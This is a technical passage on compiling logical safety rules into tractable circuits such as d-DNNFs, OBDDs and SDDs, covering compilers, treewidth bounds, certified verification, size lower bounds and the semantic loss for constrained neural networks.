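Compilers build these circuits either top-down, by searching through the possible outputs and recording the search as a circuit, or bottom-up, by building a small circuit for each clause and combining them. Top-down compilers generally need the rule in CNF. *Pruning Boolean d-DNNF Circuits Through Tseitin-Awareness* (2024) notes that the Tseitin transformation converts rules that have another form. It introduces a helper variable for each part of the formula and adds clauses that make the helper true exactly when that part is true. For V ∧ A, it adds a helper T and the clauses ¬T ∨ V, ¬T ∨ A and T ∨ ¬V ∨ ¬A. The original variables determine the value of every helper, so the number of satisfying assignments stays the same.

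### Top-down compilation

Suppose the heater controller gets two more devices. The alarm may be armed only if a backup battery B is connected, and the battery may be connected only if its charger C is on. The rule now reads

(¬H ∨ V) ∧ (¬V ∨ A) ∧ (¬A ∨ B) ∧ (¬B ∨ C)

A top-down compiler picks a variable, say A, and tries both of its values. With A = 1, the second clause is true and disappears, and the third shrinks to B. The remaining clauses fall into two groups, ¬H ∨ V and B ∧ (¬B ∨ C), which share no variables. The compiler compiles each group separately and joins the results with a decomposable AND gate. In the second group, unit propagation uses the single-literal clause B to set B = 1, which then forces C = 1.

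With A = 0, the second clause shrinks to ¬V, which forces V = 0 and then H = 0, and only ¬B ∨ C is left. The compiler splits the remaining clauses in the same way. A branch ends when it has no clauses left, so that any setting of the other variables is allowed, or when a clause has lost all its literals, so that no setting is. A decision gate on A joins the two branches:

(A ∧ B ∧ C ∧ (¬H ∨ V)) ∨ (¬A ∧ ¬V ∧ ¬H ∧ (¬B ∨ C))

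The compiler also writes the two short clauses as decision gates, for example ¬H ∨ V as (V ∧ (H ∨ ¬H)) ∨ (¬V ∧ ¬H). Each half of the circuit then allows three outputs, for a total of six, which matches the n + 1 outputs of a chain of n devices.

Many SAT solvers also search by splitting on variables, but they stop at the first satisfying assignment. Huang and Darwiche (2011) proved in *The Language of Search* that the record of an exhaustive search is a circuit equivalent to the formula, and that the search method determines the circuit's form. Splitting on variables in any order gives a free binary decision diagram, and splitting in a fixed order gives an OBDD. If the program also separates independent groups of clauses, it produces a Decision-DNNF. Compiler developers can therefore reuse techniques from SAT solvers, such as learning new clauses from dead ends.

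The search can reach the same subproblem along several branches. For example, if a rule requires an even number of four pumps to be on, the same clauses remain whether the first two pumps are both off or both on, and they require the last two to match. A compiler therefore caches the formulas it has finished and reuses the existing circuit when one comes up again. This saves both time and space. Huang and Darwiche point out that merging duplicate gates saves only space, because the program has already spent the time to build them. In practice, compilers recognise a repeated formula only if it has exactly the same clauses, so they still repeat some work.

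Compilers differ mainly in how they choose the next variable. The early compiler c2d plans the separation into groups before the search starts, and Dsharp builds on the model counter sharpSAT. *Tractable Circuits in Database Theory* (Amarilli and Capelli, 2024) describes how D4 looks for small sets of variables whose removal splits the formula into parts of similar size, and calls a SAT solver to abandon branches that contain no allowed output. *Understanding the complexity of #SAT using knowledge compilation* (2017) shows that the right variable order would let existing tools finish in polynomial time on β-acyclic formulas, and that a simple greedy procedure finds this order.

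### Bottom-up compilation

A bottom-up compiler starts with one small diagram per clause and joins them with the *apply* operation. For an AND, this is the multiplication of circuits with a shared vtree described earlier. To join two OBDDs, the compiler splits both on the first variable and joins the matching branches. In the original heater rule with V first, the clause ¬H ∨ V becomes true for V = 1 and ¬H for V = 0. The clause ¬V ∨ A becomes A for V = 1 and true for V = 0. Joining them gives A for V = 1 and ¬H for V = 0, the same circuit that a top-down compiler finds by splitting on V.

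Amarilli and Capelli name CUDD, a library for OBDDs, and the SDD compiler as examples of this approach. Apply also handles OR, so these programs can work directly from a formula's structure without converting it to CNF. Engineers can add a clause to a compiled rule with one more apply, whereas a d-DNNF compiler usually has to recompile the whole rule because d-DNNF circuits don't support a fast AND.

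### Variable order and vtrees

The size of an OBDD can depend heavily on its variable order. Suppose each of n pumps has a backup, and each pump's setting xᵢ must equal its backup's setting yᵢ. If the order is x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂ and so on, the OBDD needs one node for each xᵢ and two for each yᵢ, one for each value of xᵢ. Once a pair has been compared, its settings no longer matter, so the total is 3n decision nodes, or 60 for 20 pumps.

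If the OBDD tests all the pumps first, it has to record each pump's setting until it reaches the backups. Two different settings of the pumps require different settings of the backups, so they can't lead to the same node. The level for y₁ therefore has 2ⁿ nodes, or 1,048,576 for 20 pumps. The levels above and below it bring the total to 3(2ⁿ − 1), or 3,145,725.

*New Limits for Knowledge Compilation and Applications to Exact Model Counting* (Beame and Liew, 2018) explains a general method for proving such bounds. In this method, Alice knows the x values and Bob knows the y values. Alice follows the OBDD as far as her variables go and tells Bob which node she reached, and Bob finishes the path. If the OBDD has s nodes, her message takes about log₂ s bits. Bob needs n bits from Alice to check whether two n-bit strings are equal, so s must be at least 2ⁿ.

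For SDDs, the same choice arises with the vtree. The SDD grows linearly with n if each xᵢ sits next to its yᵢ in the tree, but if all the x's are in the left half and all the y's in the right, the root needs a separate prime for each of the 2ⁿ settings of the pumps. In this example, the clauses for different pumps share no variables, so a compiler that separates independent groups avoids the problem. It compiles each pair separately and joins the n small circuits with one AND gate.

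The order in which a bottom-up compiler combines the clauses matters too. Suppose a maintenance rule also requires all 20 pumps to be off. Only one output is now allowed, and its OBDD has 40 nodes in any variable order. But if the compiler tests all the x's first and adds the maintenance clauses last, it must first build the three-million-node diagram. Huang and Darwiche describe this growth of intermediate diagrams as a well-known problem with apply. A top-down search builds only the final diagram, although it may spend time on branches that contribute nothing to it.

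### A guarantee based on treewidth

Engineers can sometimes tell from a rule's structure that a small circuit exists for it. They draw the rule's *incidence graph*, which has a vertex for each variable and each clause, and an edge between a variable and each clause it occurs in. For the original heater rule, this graph is a simple path from H through the first clause to V, and through the second clause to A.

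*Treewidth* measures how far such a graph is from a tree. A tree decomposition arranges groups of vertices, called bags, in a tree. Every vertex must be in some bag, the two ends of every edge must share a bag, and the bags containing any given vertex must be connected in the tree. The width of a decomposition is the size of its largest bag minus one, and the graph's treewidth is the smallest width of any decomposition. The heater path needs only bags of two neighbouring vertices, so its treewidth is 1.

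A CNF formula of size n (the number of literal occurrences) and incidence treewidth k compiles into a DNNF of size 2^O(k) · n, where O(k) means at most a constant times k. *Parameterized Compilation Lower Bounds for Restricted CNF-formulas* (Mengel, 2018) states this guarantee, which goes back to a 2015 paper by Bova, Mengel and two colleagues. This size is possible because the part of the formula below a bag of the tree decomposition affects the rest only through the bag's vertices, of which there are at most k + 1. The compiler has to track which of two values each variable in the bag takes and whether the part below already satisfies each clause in the bag. The number of cases per bag therefore depends on k but not on the length of the formula.

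If the bound were exactly 2^k · n, a rule with 10,000 literal occurrences and k = 10 would need about 10 million edges. Doubling the rule's length would only double the number of edges, but raising k to 40 at the original length would increase it to about 10^16. *Knowledge Compilation, Width and Quantification* (2018) notes that formulas of bounded treewidth also have deterministic structured circuits, so the guarantee extends to circuits that can compute Z.

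Whether the guarantee applies to a compiler depends on the form the compiler produces, as the clause "at least one of these hundred valves is closed" illustrates. The clause's incidence graph is a star with the clause at the center, so its treewidth is 1. *Primal treewidth* instead uses a graph that links two variables directly whenever they share a clause. This graph links all hundred valves to each other, so the primal treewidth is 99.

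Decision-DNNFs, which top-down compilers produce, have a size bound in which the primal treewidth k affects only the constant factor. *On complexity of restricted fragments of Decision DNNF* (2025) lists as open whether they have such a bound for incidence treewidth. *Non-FPT lower bounds for structural restrictions of decision DNNF* (2017) proves that Decision-DNNFs that follow a vtree do not, because for some formulas the exponent of the size grows with the incidence treewidth. *On Compiling Structured CNFs to OBDDs* (2014) shows that OBDDs stay polynomial in size for any fixed treewidth, but Capelli and colleagues point out that they cannot achieve a bound in which treewidth affects only the constant factor. SDDs and the newer tree decision diagrams can achieve such a bound.

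Safety rules often contain conditions that are awkward to write as clauses, such as "at most three of these pumps may run". *Compilation and Fast Model Counting beyond CNF* (de Colnet, Szeider and Zhang, 2025) extends the guarantee to formulas that include such limits, if the threshold is a fixed number, and to parity conditions. The exponent in the paper's bound includes large constants, so the result is mostly useful to engineers for identifying which rules are tractable in principle.

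### The scale reached in practice

The model counting competition gives some idea of how large a rule today's programs can handle. *The Model Counting Competitions 2021-2023* (2025) describes separate tracks for plain, weighted and projected counting, the last of which covers formulas with variables that should not affect the count.

In *Certified Knowledge Compilation with Application to Formally Verified Model Counting*, Bryant, Nawrocki and colleagues (2025) ran D4 on the 180 different public formulas from the plain and weighted tracks of 2022, which have between 250 and 2,753,207 clauses. On a laptop with 64 GB of memory, D4 compiled 123 of them within 4,000 seconds each. They converted all but one of the results into their own circuit format. The circuits' sizes (gates plus edges) ranged from 304 to about 1.8 billion, with a median of 774,883. The median circuit is smaller than the game-map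 circuit that KLay evaluated in 1.59 milliseconds per batch. Without shared parts, the median circuit would be 11.6 times as large, and one would be 52,410 times as large.

A small addition to a constraint can make it go from easy to infeasible to compile. Fichte and Szeider (2026), in *count-catcher*, used the compiler D4 to count the monotone functions of seven yes-or-no variables, meaning functions that never switch from true to false when an input switches from false to true. D4 compiled the formula in 26 seconds, but the same problem with eight variables was infeasible. An engineer who adds one component to a rule may therefore have to run the compiler to find out whether the rule still compiles.

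### Checking the circuit against the rule

A compiler is a complicated, heavily optimised program, and a mistake in it could produce a circuit that accepts a forbidden output. Bryant and colleagues ran D4 thousands of times without finding a wrong result, but those runs don't prove that it will compile the next rule correctly. For each circuit, their system CPOG, first published in 2023, generates a proof that the circuit is equivalent to the original CNF. A small program then checks the proof, so engineers don't have to trust the compiler or the proof generator.

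The proof covers both directions of the equivalence. The *reverse* direction shows that every output the circuit accepts satisfies the rule, which is what safety requires. It takes one pass through the circuit per clause. A literal guarantees the clause if it occurs in it. An AND gate guarantees the clause if at least one of its inputs does, and an OR gate if all of its inputs do. Consider again the circuit for the original heater rule:

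(V ∧ A ∧ (H ∨ ¬H)) ∨ (¬V ∧ ¬H ∧ (A ∨ ¬A))

For the clause ¬H ∨ V, the left half contains V and the right half contains ¬H, so each half guarantees the clause. For ¬V ∨ A, the left half contains A and the right half contains ¬V. If a faulty compiler had replaced ¬H in the right half with H ∨ ¬H, the circuit would accept 100 and 101, and the test for the first clause would fail.

The *forward* direction shows that the circuit accepts every output the rule allows. A circuit without its right half would pass the reverse test, but it would block 000, the stored fallback, and give the wrong value for Z. For the heater, the forward proof has two cases. If V = 1, the second clause forces A = 1, so the left half is true. If V = 0, the first clause forces H = 0, so the right half is true.

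For larger circuits, the generator uses a SAT solver to show that no output satisfies the rule while making the root false. It writes the proof as a list of clauses, each with the earlier clauses it follows from. To check each clause, the checker assumes the clause is false and applies unit propagation to the earlier clauses listed with it until it reaches a contradiction. The checker also confirms that the circuit is decomposable and deterministic.

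Bryant and colleagues wrote one version of the checker in C for speed and another in Lean 4, a programming language that can also check proofs about programs. They proved in Lean that if the checker accepts a circuit, the circuit is equivalent to the formula, and that the probabilities computed from it are correct. While writing this proof, they discovered that their proof format allowed a seemingly harmless choice that would have let the checker accept false proofs.

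They also found that the checks in an earlier system, CD4, accepted a wrong circuit for the rule x₁ ∨ x₃. The rule allows six of the eight settings of three variables, but the circuit allowed only four. CD4 relied on a proof checker that lets a step remove some of a formula's solutions, provided at least one remains. In this example the error only makes the rule stricter, but it would distort any probabilities computed from the circuit.

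### What verification costs

With the C checker and a limit of 10,000 seconds, Bryant and colleagues fully verified 111 of the 123 circuits. For seven others they could prove only the reverse direction, which still rules out forbidden outputs. Verification took a median of 12.5 times as long as compilation (range 0.27 to 177), and some proof files exceeded 150 GB. On all but the smallest problems in a reduced set, the verified checker took a median of 3.54 times as long as the C version.

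Engineers who use the verified checker still have to trust Lean's core and the compiler that turns Lean code into a running program. They also have to check that the checker read the right formula, which they can do by printing the formula and comparing it with the original file. If they later convert the circuit into another format, such as KLay's layers for a GPU, the proof does not cover the converted version.

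In Fichte and Szeider's later tests, the C checker reported wrong counts for 7 of 91 circuits, while the verified checker got all 91 right. In one case, the error started at the fourteenth digit of a nineteen-digit number. The circuits were correct. A fault in the C checker's arithmetic caused the errors, and changing one line fixed it. The verified checker relied on two unproved statements in a software library, but Fichte and Szeider supplied proofs that removed this dependency.

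The tool count-catcher turns the result of a count into a theorem in Lean. It tests the reverse direction for 63 clauses at a time, using the individual bits of a machine word, so the proof file doesn't need to cover that direction. This omission halves the file in the median case, and count-catcher's checks take about a quarter of the time of the earlier verified checker. Count-catcher doesn't yet handle weighted counts, so a system that needs a verified Z still has to use CPOG. For rules with helper variables, Fichte and Szeider describe an extension of CPOG called SCPOG. Its checker guarantees that the circuit and formula agree on the variables that matter, but it doesn't verify the counts computed from the circuit.

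Generating the proofs now limits verification more than checking them does. Of the same 180 competition formulas, D4 again compiled 123, and count-catcher turned 96 of those into theorems. The proof generator ran out of time or memory on 26 of the remaining 27, and at least 20 of those 26 had circuits with more than 10 million gates and edges.

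## When the circuit becomes too large

D4 failed to compile 57 of the 180 competition formulas within its limits of time and memory. Engineers can't tell from such a failure whether a better compiler would succeed or whether the rule has no small circuit. For some rules, researchers have proved that no small circuit exists. These lower bounds are *unconditional*, meaning that they would hold even if P = NP, because they apply to the number of gates in any correct circuit, however a compiler finds it.

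### How a small circuit splits the variables

Suppose n pipes each have an inner and an outer valve, and at least one of the two must be closed. If xᵢ means that the inner valve of pipe i is closed and yᵢ that the outer one is, the rule reads

(x₁ ∨ y₁) ∧ (x₂ ∨ y₂) ∧ … ∧ (xₙ ∨ yₙ)

The circuit's size stays linear in n if the vtree keeps each pair together, as with the pumps and their backups. Amarilli and colleagues show that every structured DNNF needs about 2ⁿ gates at the split if the vtree instead puts all inner valves on one side and all outer valves on the other.

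Their proof starts with the outputs whose traces pass through one gate at the split. The part of a trace below the gate shares no variables with the part outside it, so the circuit also accepts any combination of the lower part of one such trace with the outer part of another. The outputs through one gate therefore form a *rectangle*, which consists of every combination of a set of inner-valve settings with a set of outer-valve settings, all of them allowed. A circuit with few gates at the split would cover all the allowed outputs with few rectangles.

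The pipe rule makes this impossible. There are 2ⁿ outputs that close exactly one valve on each pipe. Any two differ on some pipe, where one closes only the inner valve and the other only the outer valve. If both were in the same rectangle, the circuit would also accept a mixture that leaves both valves of that pipe open, which the rule forbids. So each of these outputs needs its own rectangle. The argument doesn't assume determinism, so giving up fast counting would not make the circuit smaller.

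Beame and Liew extended the Alice-and-Bob argument from OBDDs to SDDs with any vtree. Every vtree has a node with between a third and two thirds of the variables below it. Bob gets those variables and Alice gets the rest. Once Alice fixes her variables in the SDD, at most one of the subcircuits that remain at Bob's node can match his values. If Alice guessed the right subcircuit, she could name it in log₂ s bits, where s is the size of the SDD. A theorem by Mihalis Yannakakis converts this scheme into a conversation without guessing that takes at most (log₂ s + 1)² bits. If every such division of the variables requires at least C bits of conversation, the SDD must have size at least 2^(√C − 1), which is 2^99 for C = 10,000.

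### Rules with no good split

A better vtree solves the problem with the pipes. A DNNF without a vtree has even more freedom, because it can divide the variables differently in different parts of the circuit. *A Strongly Exponential Separation of DNNFs from CNF Formulas* constructs rules for which neither a better vtree nor this extra freedom helps. Each clause requires at least one of two variables to be true, and no variable occurs in more than three clauses. If we draw the variables as points and the clauses as lines between them, we get an *expander*, a sparse graph in which any group of at most half the points has at least c times as many neighbours outside the group as it has points, for some fixed c above zero. Any division of the variables into two large groups therefore leaves many clauses connecting the groups.

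The proof starts from the fact that every trace contains a gate with between a quarter and a half of the n variables below it. Because the graph is an expander, at least cn/18 clauses, no two of which share a variable, have one variable below this gate and the other outside it. For each of these clauses, the same variable must be true in every trace through the gate. Otherwise, one trace would make only the variable below the gate true, and another would make only the variable outside it true. Replacing the part of the first trace below the gate with that of the second would then produce a trace that violates the clause.

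All outputs through the gate therefore have the same cn/18 variables set to true. Requiring each of these variables to be true cuts the number of allowed outputs to at most 8/9 of what it was, so a single gate accounts for at most a fraction (8/9)^(cn/18) of the allowed outputs. The circuit needs at least (9/8)^(cn/18) gates to cover them all.

This lower bound grows exponentially, but with a small base. Even with c = 1, the largest value possible, it is only about 700 gates for 1,000 variables, but about 10^28 for 10,000. The proof therefore doesn't rule out a manageable circuit for a rule with a few hundred variables, although the smallest circuit may well be much larger than the bound.

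Most lower bounds concern formulas constructed to be hard. Amarilli and colleagues proved one for every *monotone* CNF (one without negations) in which the clauses have bounded length and each variable occurs in a bounded number of clauses. If such a formula has treewidth k, its smallest DNNF has size 2^Ω(k), where Ω(k) means at least a constant times k. For these formulas, no compiler that produces DNNFs can avoid circuits that grow exponentially with treewidth.

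### Which safety rules compile well

Swapping the meanings of true and false for a variable doesn't change a circuit's size, so the bounds extend to many rules with negations. Swapping them for every variable turns "at least one of these two" into "not both of these two", so a plant where each machine conflicts with only three others can have a rule that needs an exponentially large circuit.

The number of conflicts alone doesn't determine how hard a rule is to compile. If only one of 100 machines may run at a time, the rule has 4,950 clauses but allows only 101 outputs, and an OBDD with about 200 nodes can represent it. The bound of Amarilli and colleagues doesn't apply because each variable occurs in 99 clauses. Compilation is hard when conflicts link machines across the whole plant and no simple summary, such as a count, can replace the individual settings.

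The same is true of dependencies like those in the heater rule. If each device requires only one parent device, the dependencies form a tree and the circuit grows linearly. But suppose each pump requires three valves and each valve serves three pumps. Defining each pump's variable as true when the pump is off turns every dependency into a clause without negations ("pump off or valve open"). The exponential bound therefore applies if the network of pumps and valves has high treewidth.

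*A Complexity Map of Probabilistic Reasoning for Neurosymbolic Classification Techniques* (Ledaguenel, Hudelot and Khouadjia, 2024) classifies several kinds of rule common in systems that combine neural networks with logic. It gives efficient methods for compiling limits on a count and routes through graphs without cycles. The table adds more cases, and its last column lists the information that has to pass from one part of the circuit to the next, which largely determines the circuit's size.

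| Rule | Circuit size | Information passed on |
|---|---|---|
| At most t of n devices run | at most n(t + 1) OBDD nodes | number running so far |
| Each device requires one parent device | linear | the parent's setting |
| A route through a network without cycles | at most about junctions × connections | the junction reached |
| Whole-number loads add up to at most L | at most n(L + 1) OBDD nodes | total load so far |
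| Binary numbers satisfy x + y = z | linear, if the OBDD reads matching digits together | the carry |
| Conflicts or dependencies, few per device, treewidth k | at least 2^Ω(k) for any DNNF | settings of many linked devices |
| Each of n robots gets its own dock | at least 2^Ω(√n) for any DNNF | which docks are taken |

For "at most 3 of 100 pumps may run", the first row gives at most 400 nodes. A CNF without helper variables would need 3,921,225 clauses, one for each group of four pumps.

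Multiplication is harder than addition to compile into a small OBDD. Randal Bryant proved in 1991 that an OBDD for the middle digit of the product of two n-digit binary numbers grows exponentially with n, whatever the variable order. A rule that limits electrical power, the product of voltage and current, may have the same problem if its variables are the binary digits of the two measurements.

Routes on an open grid are also harder than routes without cycles, because a route can cross the middle of the grid many times. A circuit that divides the grid there has to distinguish the ways the pieces of a route on one side can connect the crossing points, and the number of ways grows exponentially with the grid's side length. This explains why the usual constructions become large, but it doesn't prove that every circuit must. The circuit for the 12 × 12 game map in the KLay measurements was still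 practical.

### Why small rules combine into a large circuit

In the example of the robots and docks, two rules that each have a small circuit require a much larger one when combined. The controller has n² variables, one for each pair of a robot and a dock. The first rule requires that each robot get exactly one dock. Its conditions for different robots share no variables, so its circuit has size proportional to n². The second rule requires that each dock get exactly one robot, and its circuit also has size proportional to n². But Beame and Liew show that any DNNF for the two rules together has size at least 2^Ω(√n).

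A vtree that groups the variables by robot suits the first rule, and one that groups them by dock suits the second, but no vtree can keep both rules small when n is large. If one did, multiplying the two circuits would give a circuit of size at most about n⁴, which is too small to represent both rules together. An OBDD that reads the variables robot by robot, for example, needs a separate node after each robot for every possible set of occupied docks. That adds up to 2^20 such nodes for 20 robots, or about a million, and about 10^12 for 40 robots.

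Ledaguenel and colleagues prove that the related rule for *matchings*, in which no robot or dock may appear in two pairs, has no small DNNF in general either. Standard matching algorithms can still find the most probable allowed output in polynomial time, without a circuit. Engineers who need only that output can therefore enforce the rule exactly, even when they can't compile it into a small circuit.

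A combined circuit can also become too large when each rule has a small circuit under every vtree. *Lower Bounds on Intermediate Results in Bottom-Up Knowledge Compilation* (de Colnet and Mengel, 2021) studies parity rules on networks, such as a requirement that an even number of pipes be open at each junction of a pipe network. The rule for one junction has a circuit of linear size under any vtree. But if the number of pipes per junction is bounded, the smallest DNNF for all the junctions together is exponential in the network's treewidth. Much of the growth that repeated multiplication allows is therefore unavoidable for these rules.

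The allowed outputs of such a network are still easy to count with linear algebra. A connected network with J junctions and P pipes has 2^(P − J + 1) of them. Mengel notes that counting is also easy for systems of parity equations in general, so the exponential size comes from the circuit form, not from any difficulty in counting.

De Colnet and Mengel also show that bottom-up compilation sometimes cannot avoid large intermediate circuits, even when the final circuit is tiny. Suppose the parity rules contradict one another, but every clause includes the exception "or the plant is shut down". Together, the clauses then mean that the plant must be shut down, so the final circuit is a single input. For some networks, any bottom-up compiler that produces structured DNNFs must still build an intermediate circuit of exponential size, even if it reorders the clauses or changes the vtree along the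 way.

A team can reduce the risk by limiting the types of rule it writes. *A characterization of efficiently compilable constraint languages* (2023) determines exactly which fixed sets of constraint types a team can always combine without the circuit becoming too large. If a set has a property called strong blockwise decomposability, a program can compile any system of its constraints into a DNNF of linear size in polynomial time. The property is decidable, so a team could check its rule language before writing any rules.

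### Stricter and looser rules

When a rule doesn't compile, engineers can replace it with a stricter one that does. Suppose 100 machines may draw at most 10,000 kilowatts in total, and their loads are known to the watt. An OBDD may have to distinguish up to about ten million running totals at each level. If engineers round each load up to the next 10 kilowatts, at most 1,001 totals remain. Every output that satisfies the rounded rule also satisfies the original, but the plant may leave up to 1,000 kilowatts of its capacity unused.

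Checking that the replacement is safe takes polynomial time, even if the original has no small circuit. The engineers only need to test whether the replacement's DNNF implies each clause of the original CNF, and each of these tests is fast on a DNNF.

However, a stricter rule can exclude most good outputs. Allowing a vehicle to move only east or south on a grid eliminates cycles and makes the route rule easy to compile, but it leaves only 20 of the 184 routes between opposite corners on a 4 × 4 grid of points, and only 252 of 1,262,816 on a 6 × 6 grid. If an obstacle requires a detour, the stricter rule may leave no route, and the system then needs a stored fallback.

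How much a small circuit can preserve depends on the rule. *Lower Bounds for Approximate Knowledge Compilation* (de Colnet and Mengel, 2020) distinguishes two ways of measuring the error. A *weak* approximation with error ε disagrees with the rule on at most a share ε of all 2ⁿ outputs. This standard can be very lax. If a rule allows 2^50 of 2^100 outputs, a circuit that forbids everything is wrong about only one output in 2^50. A *strong* approximation may be wrong about at most ε times the number of allowed outputs. With ε = 0.1, a circuit that errs only by forbidding allowed outputs must keep at least 90% of them.

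For some rules, even weak approximations with error below one half require exponentially large d-DNNFs. De Colnet and Mengel prove the same for strong approximations with any ε below 1, using rules made of m = n/100 suitably chosen parity checks on n variables. Such a rule allows at least 2^(n − m) outputs, but a rectangle that contains no forbidden output and has at least a third of the variables on each side covers at most 2^(n − 2m + 2). For 10,000 variables, a stricter circuit that keeps only 1% of the allowed outputs would need about 3 × 10^27 gates. This calculation works even if the rectangles overlap, so it also applies to DNNFs. They left open whether similar bounds hold for DNNFs that may wrongly allow some outputs.

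Some load limits can be represented exactly only by exponentially large OBDDs, but for any ε > 0, they have a strong approximation whose OBDD is polynomial in n and 1/ε. For safety, the approximation must also never accept a combination of loads that exceeds the exact limit, which rounding the loads up ensures.

A looser rule, such as one that leaves out a few troublesome clauses, keeps every good output but lets some forbidden ones through. It is unsafe by itself, but checking a complete output against the original CNF is fast, so the system can sample from the looser circuit, check the result and draw again if it fails. The accepted outputs follow the correctly conditioned distribution. The expected number of draws is the looser rule's Z divided by the original rule's Z, which is low if samples rarely violate the missing clauses, although the running time still has no fixed limit.

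### Splitting by context and solving at runtime

Some variables describe a situation that the controller observes but doesn't choose. Engineers can fix these variables in advance and compile a separate circuit for each situation. This can help a great deal when different situations need different vtrees.

In a warehouse with m robots and m zones, a robot may not work in any zone while it is charging, and no robot may work in a closed zone. The chargers share a power line with the cleaning equipment, so no robot may charge while any zone is closed for cleaning. If at least one robot is charging, all zones must be open, and the remaining conditions can be checked separately for each robot. If no robot is charging, they can be checked separately for each zone. A free binary decision diagram can use a different variable order in each case, and its size is proportional to m². An SDD must use one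 vtree for both cases, and by Beame and Liew's bound for this pattern, its size is at least 2^(√(m/3) − 1). Using two SDDs, one for each case, avoids the conflict because each can have its own vtree.

The size bounds for DNNFs still apply after splitting. Decision gates on the context variables would join the separate circuits into a single DNNF for the whole rule, so together the circuits must be at least about as large as the smallest such DNNF. Splitting saves space only if the engineers leave out situations they don't expect, and the system then needs a fallback for those situations. Fixing one variable lowers the treewidth by at most one, so fixing 40 context variables can reduce a treewidth of 60 to 20 at best.

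The remaining option is to solve the original rule at runtime. A SAT solver preserves both safety and good outputs, but there is no useful bound on its running time. If the system needs Z, it has to run a model counter instead, and the lower bounds apply again. Mengel points out that the search of a counter such as Cachet or sharpSAT can be recorded as a DNNF, and that the counter needs at least as many steps as this DNNF has gates, even with perfect caching and the best possible choice of variables.

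Some rules can be handled by a specialised algorithm with a guaranteed time limit, which a general solver lacks. The expander formulas have only two variables per clause, so a polynomial-time algorithm can find an allowed output even though every DNNF for them is enormous. Matching algorithms do the same for the dock rules, as does linear algebra for parity rules. But these methods support fewer queries than a circuit does. For example, finding the most probable allowed output is NP-hard in general for the expander formulas.

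### Approximate counting without determinism

Giving up determinism can make a circuit exponentially smaller. A list of approved configurations, each leaving some switches free, is a DNNF because it is an OR of simple ANDs. A d-DNNF has to separate the configurations that overlap. Amarilli and colleagues described it as a long-standing open problem to prove a strong lower bound on how much this separation increases the circuit's size.

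*#CFG and #DNNF admit FPRAS*, by Meel and de Colnet, uses random sampling to correct for the resulting double counting. The algorithm works upwards from the circuit's inputs and keeps several random samples of the partial outputs that each gate accepts. Every partial output enters a sample with the same probability p, which the algorithm adjusts so that a sample has about 16n members. The gate therefore accepts about 16n/p partial outputs.

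At an AND gate, the algorithm combines each member of one input's sample with each member of the other's and randomly discards some results to keep the sample small. At an OR gate, it keeps a partial output from one input only if no earlier input also accepts it. In the overlapping heater circuit (V ∧ A) ∨ (¬V ∧ ¬H) ∨ (¬H ∧ A), this step discards 001 and 011 from the third part because the first two parts already accept them, so the total is four outputs instead of six.

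Samples at different gates depend on one another because they reuse the same earlier samples. Previous methods kept them independent, which took more than polynomial time. Meel and de Colnet allow the dependence and prove that it stays small enough for the estimate to be accurate.

The same technique can draw allowed outputs almost uniformly at random. Its errors affect only how often each allowed output appears, so the sampler never returns a forbidden one. With a small probability it returns nothing, so a controller would again need a fallback.

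The method remains theoretical because of its running time. To estimate the count to within a relative error ε, with a probability of at most δ of missing that target, it takes on the order of

n^15 · |P|^14 · ε^(−4) · log(1/δ)

steps, where |P| is the size of the circuit after a preparation step that limits its depth. That step alone can square the size. For n = 100, |P| = 1,000 and an error of 10%, the bound is about 10^76 steps, ignoring constant factors and the term for δ. Even if the algorithm needed 10^50 times fewer steps in practice, a computer performing 10^18 steps per second would take about three years to produce one estimate.

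## Using the compiled constraint in training and in the output layer

If a rule's circuit is small enough to build, it can also help during training. Training software can use it to calculate how a small change in any of the network's outputs would change Z, the total probability of obeying the rule. Engineers can add a term to the training objective that rewards a larger Z, but this doesn't guarantee that the network will obey the rule. They can guarantee it by making the circuit the network's last layer, which gives forbidden outputs probability zero.

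### Semantic loss

*A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) introduced the *semantic loss*, which is the negative natural logarithm of Z. For the heater reading with Z = 0.65, it is −ln 0.65 = 0.43. The loss is zero if the network puts all its probability on allowed outputs, and it grows without limit as Z approaches zero. Engineers multiply it by a weight and add it to the ordinary training loss. Computing it doesn't require knowing the correct output, so the network can also learn from unlabelled examples.

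Xu and colleagues proved that, up to a constant factor, −log Z is the only loss that meets a few requirements. For example, a stricter rule must never have a lower loss, and a rule that fixes only one variable must have the same loss as an ordinary training label for that variable. Using −log Z also means that two logical formulas with the same meaning always have the same loss.

Methods based on fuzzy logic, which replace AND and OR with arithmetic on numbers between 0 and 1, don't have this property. If AND multiplies its inputs and the alarm A has probability 0.9, the rule A gets the value 0.9, but the equivalent rule A ∧ A gets 0.81. Xu and colleagues tried two fuzzy versions of the rule "exactly one class is correct". One always equaled 1 and the other stayed within 0.01 of 1, so neither gave the network a useful training signal.

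The gradient of the semantic loss comes from the upward and downward passes that compute each variable's conditioned probability. If the network's outputs are independent, the loss changes with the score s of a variable at the rate

(the network's probability for the variable) − (its probability after conditioning on the rule).

For the heater this is 0.6 − 0.415 = 0.185, for the vent 0.5 − 0.692 = −0.192, and for the alarm 0.9 − 0.969 = −0.069. Training moves each score in the opposite direction, so the heater becomes less likely to be on and the vent and alarm more likely. A step of size 1 changes the three probabilities to 0.555, 0.548 and 0.906 and raises Z from 0.65 to 0.70.

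The semantic loss can also push a network to be more certain than the data justify. Suppose 000 and 111 are equally likely to be correct. Setting every switch's probability to 0.5 gives Z = 0.5 and a loss of 0.69. With independent outputs, the network can reach zero loss only by fixing at least two of the three switches, which rules out at least one of 000 and 111. The loss therefore pushes the network towards one of them, even when the sensor reading gives no reason to prefer it.

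### Why a low loss is not a guarantee

The original experiments used small networks that are now mainly of historical interest. In one, the network learned to recognise handwritten digits from only 100 labelled images. Applying the semantic loss for "exactly one class" to the unlabelled images raised its accuracy from 78.5% to 98.4%. In the 4 × 4 grid task described earlier, the semantic loss raised the share of valid paths to 69.9%. In a third task, where the network predicted how people would rank four kinds of sushi from their ranking of six others, it raised the share of valid rankings from 2.7% to 55.3%. When Ahmed and colleagues repeated the last two comparisons in 2022, they measured somewhat higher shares with the semantic loss.

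Large gains like these still leave many violations, and even a much lower loss would not rule them out. An average loss of 0.01 could mean that Z is 0.99 for every input, or that Z is 1 for 99 inputs out of 100 and 0.37 for the other one. *A Probabilistic Neuro-symbolic Layer for Algebraic Constraint Satisfaction* (Kurscheidt, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) argues that even a 0.001% probability of breaking a constraint can be harmful in applications such as autonomous driving. At ten sampled actions a second, that probability leads to about one violation every three hours.

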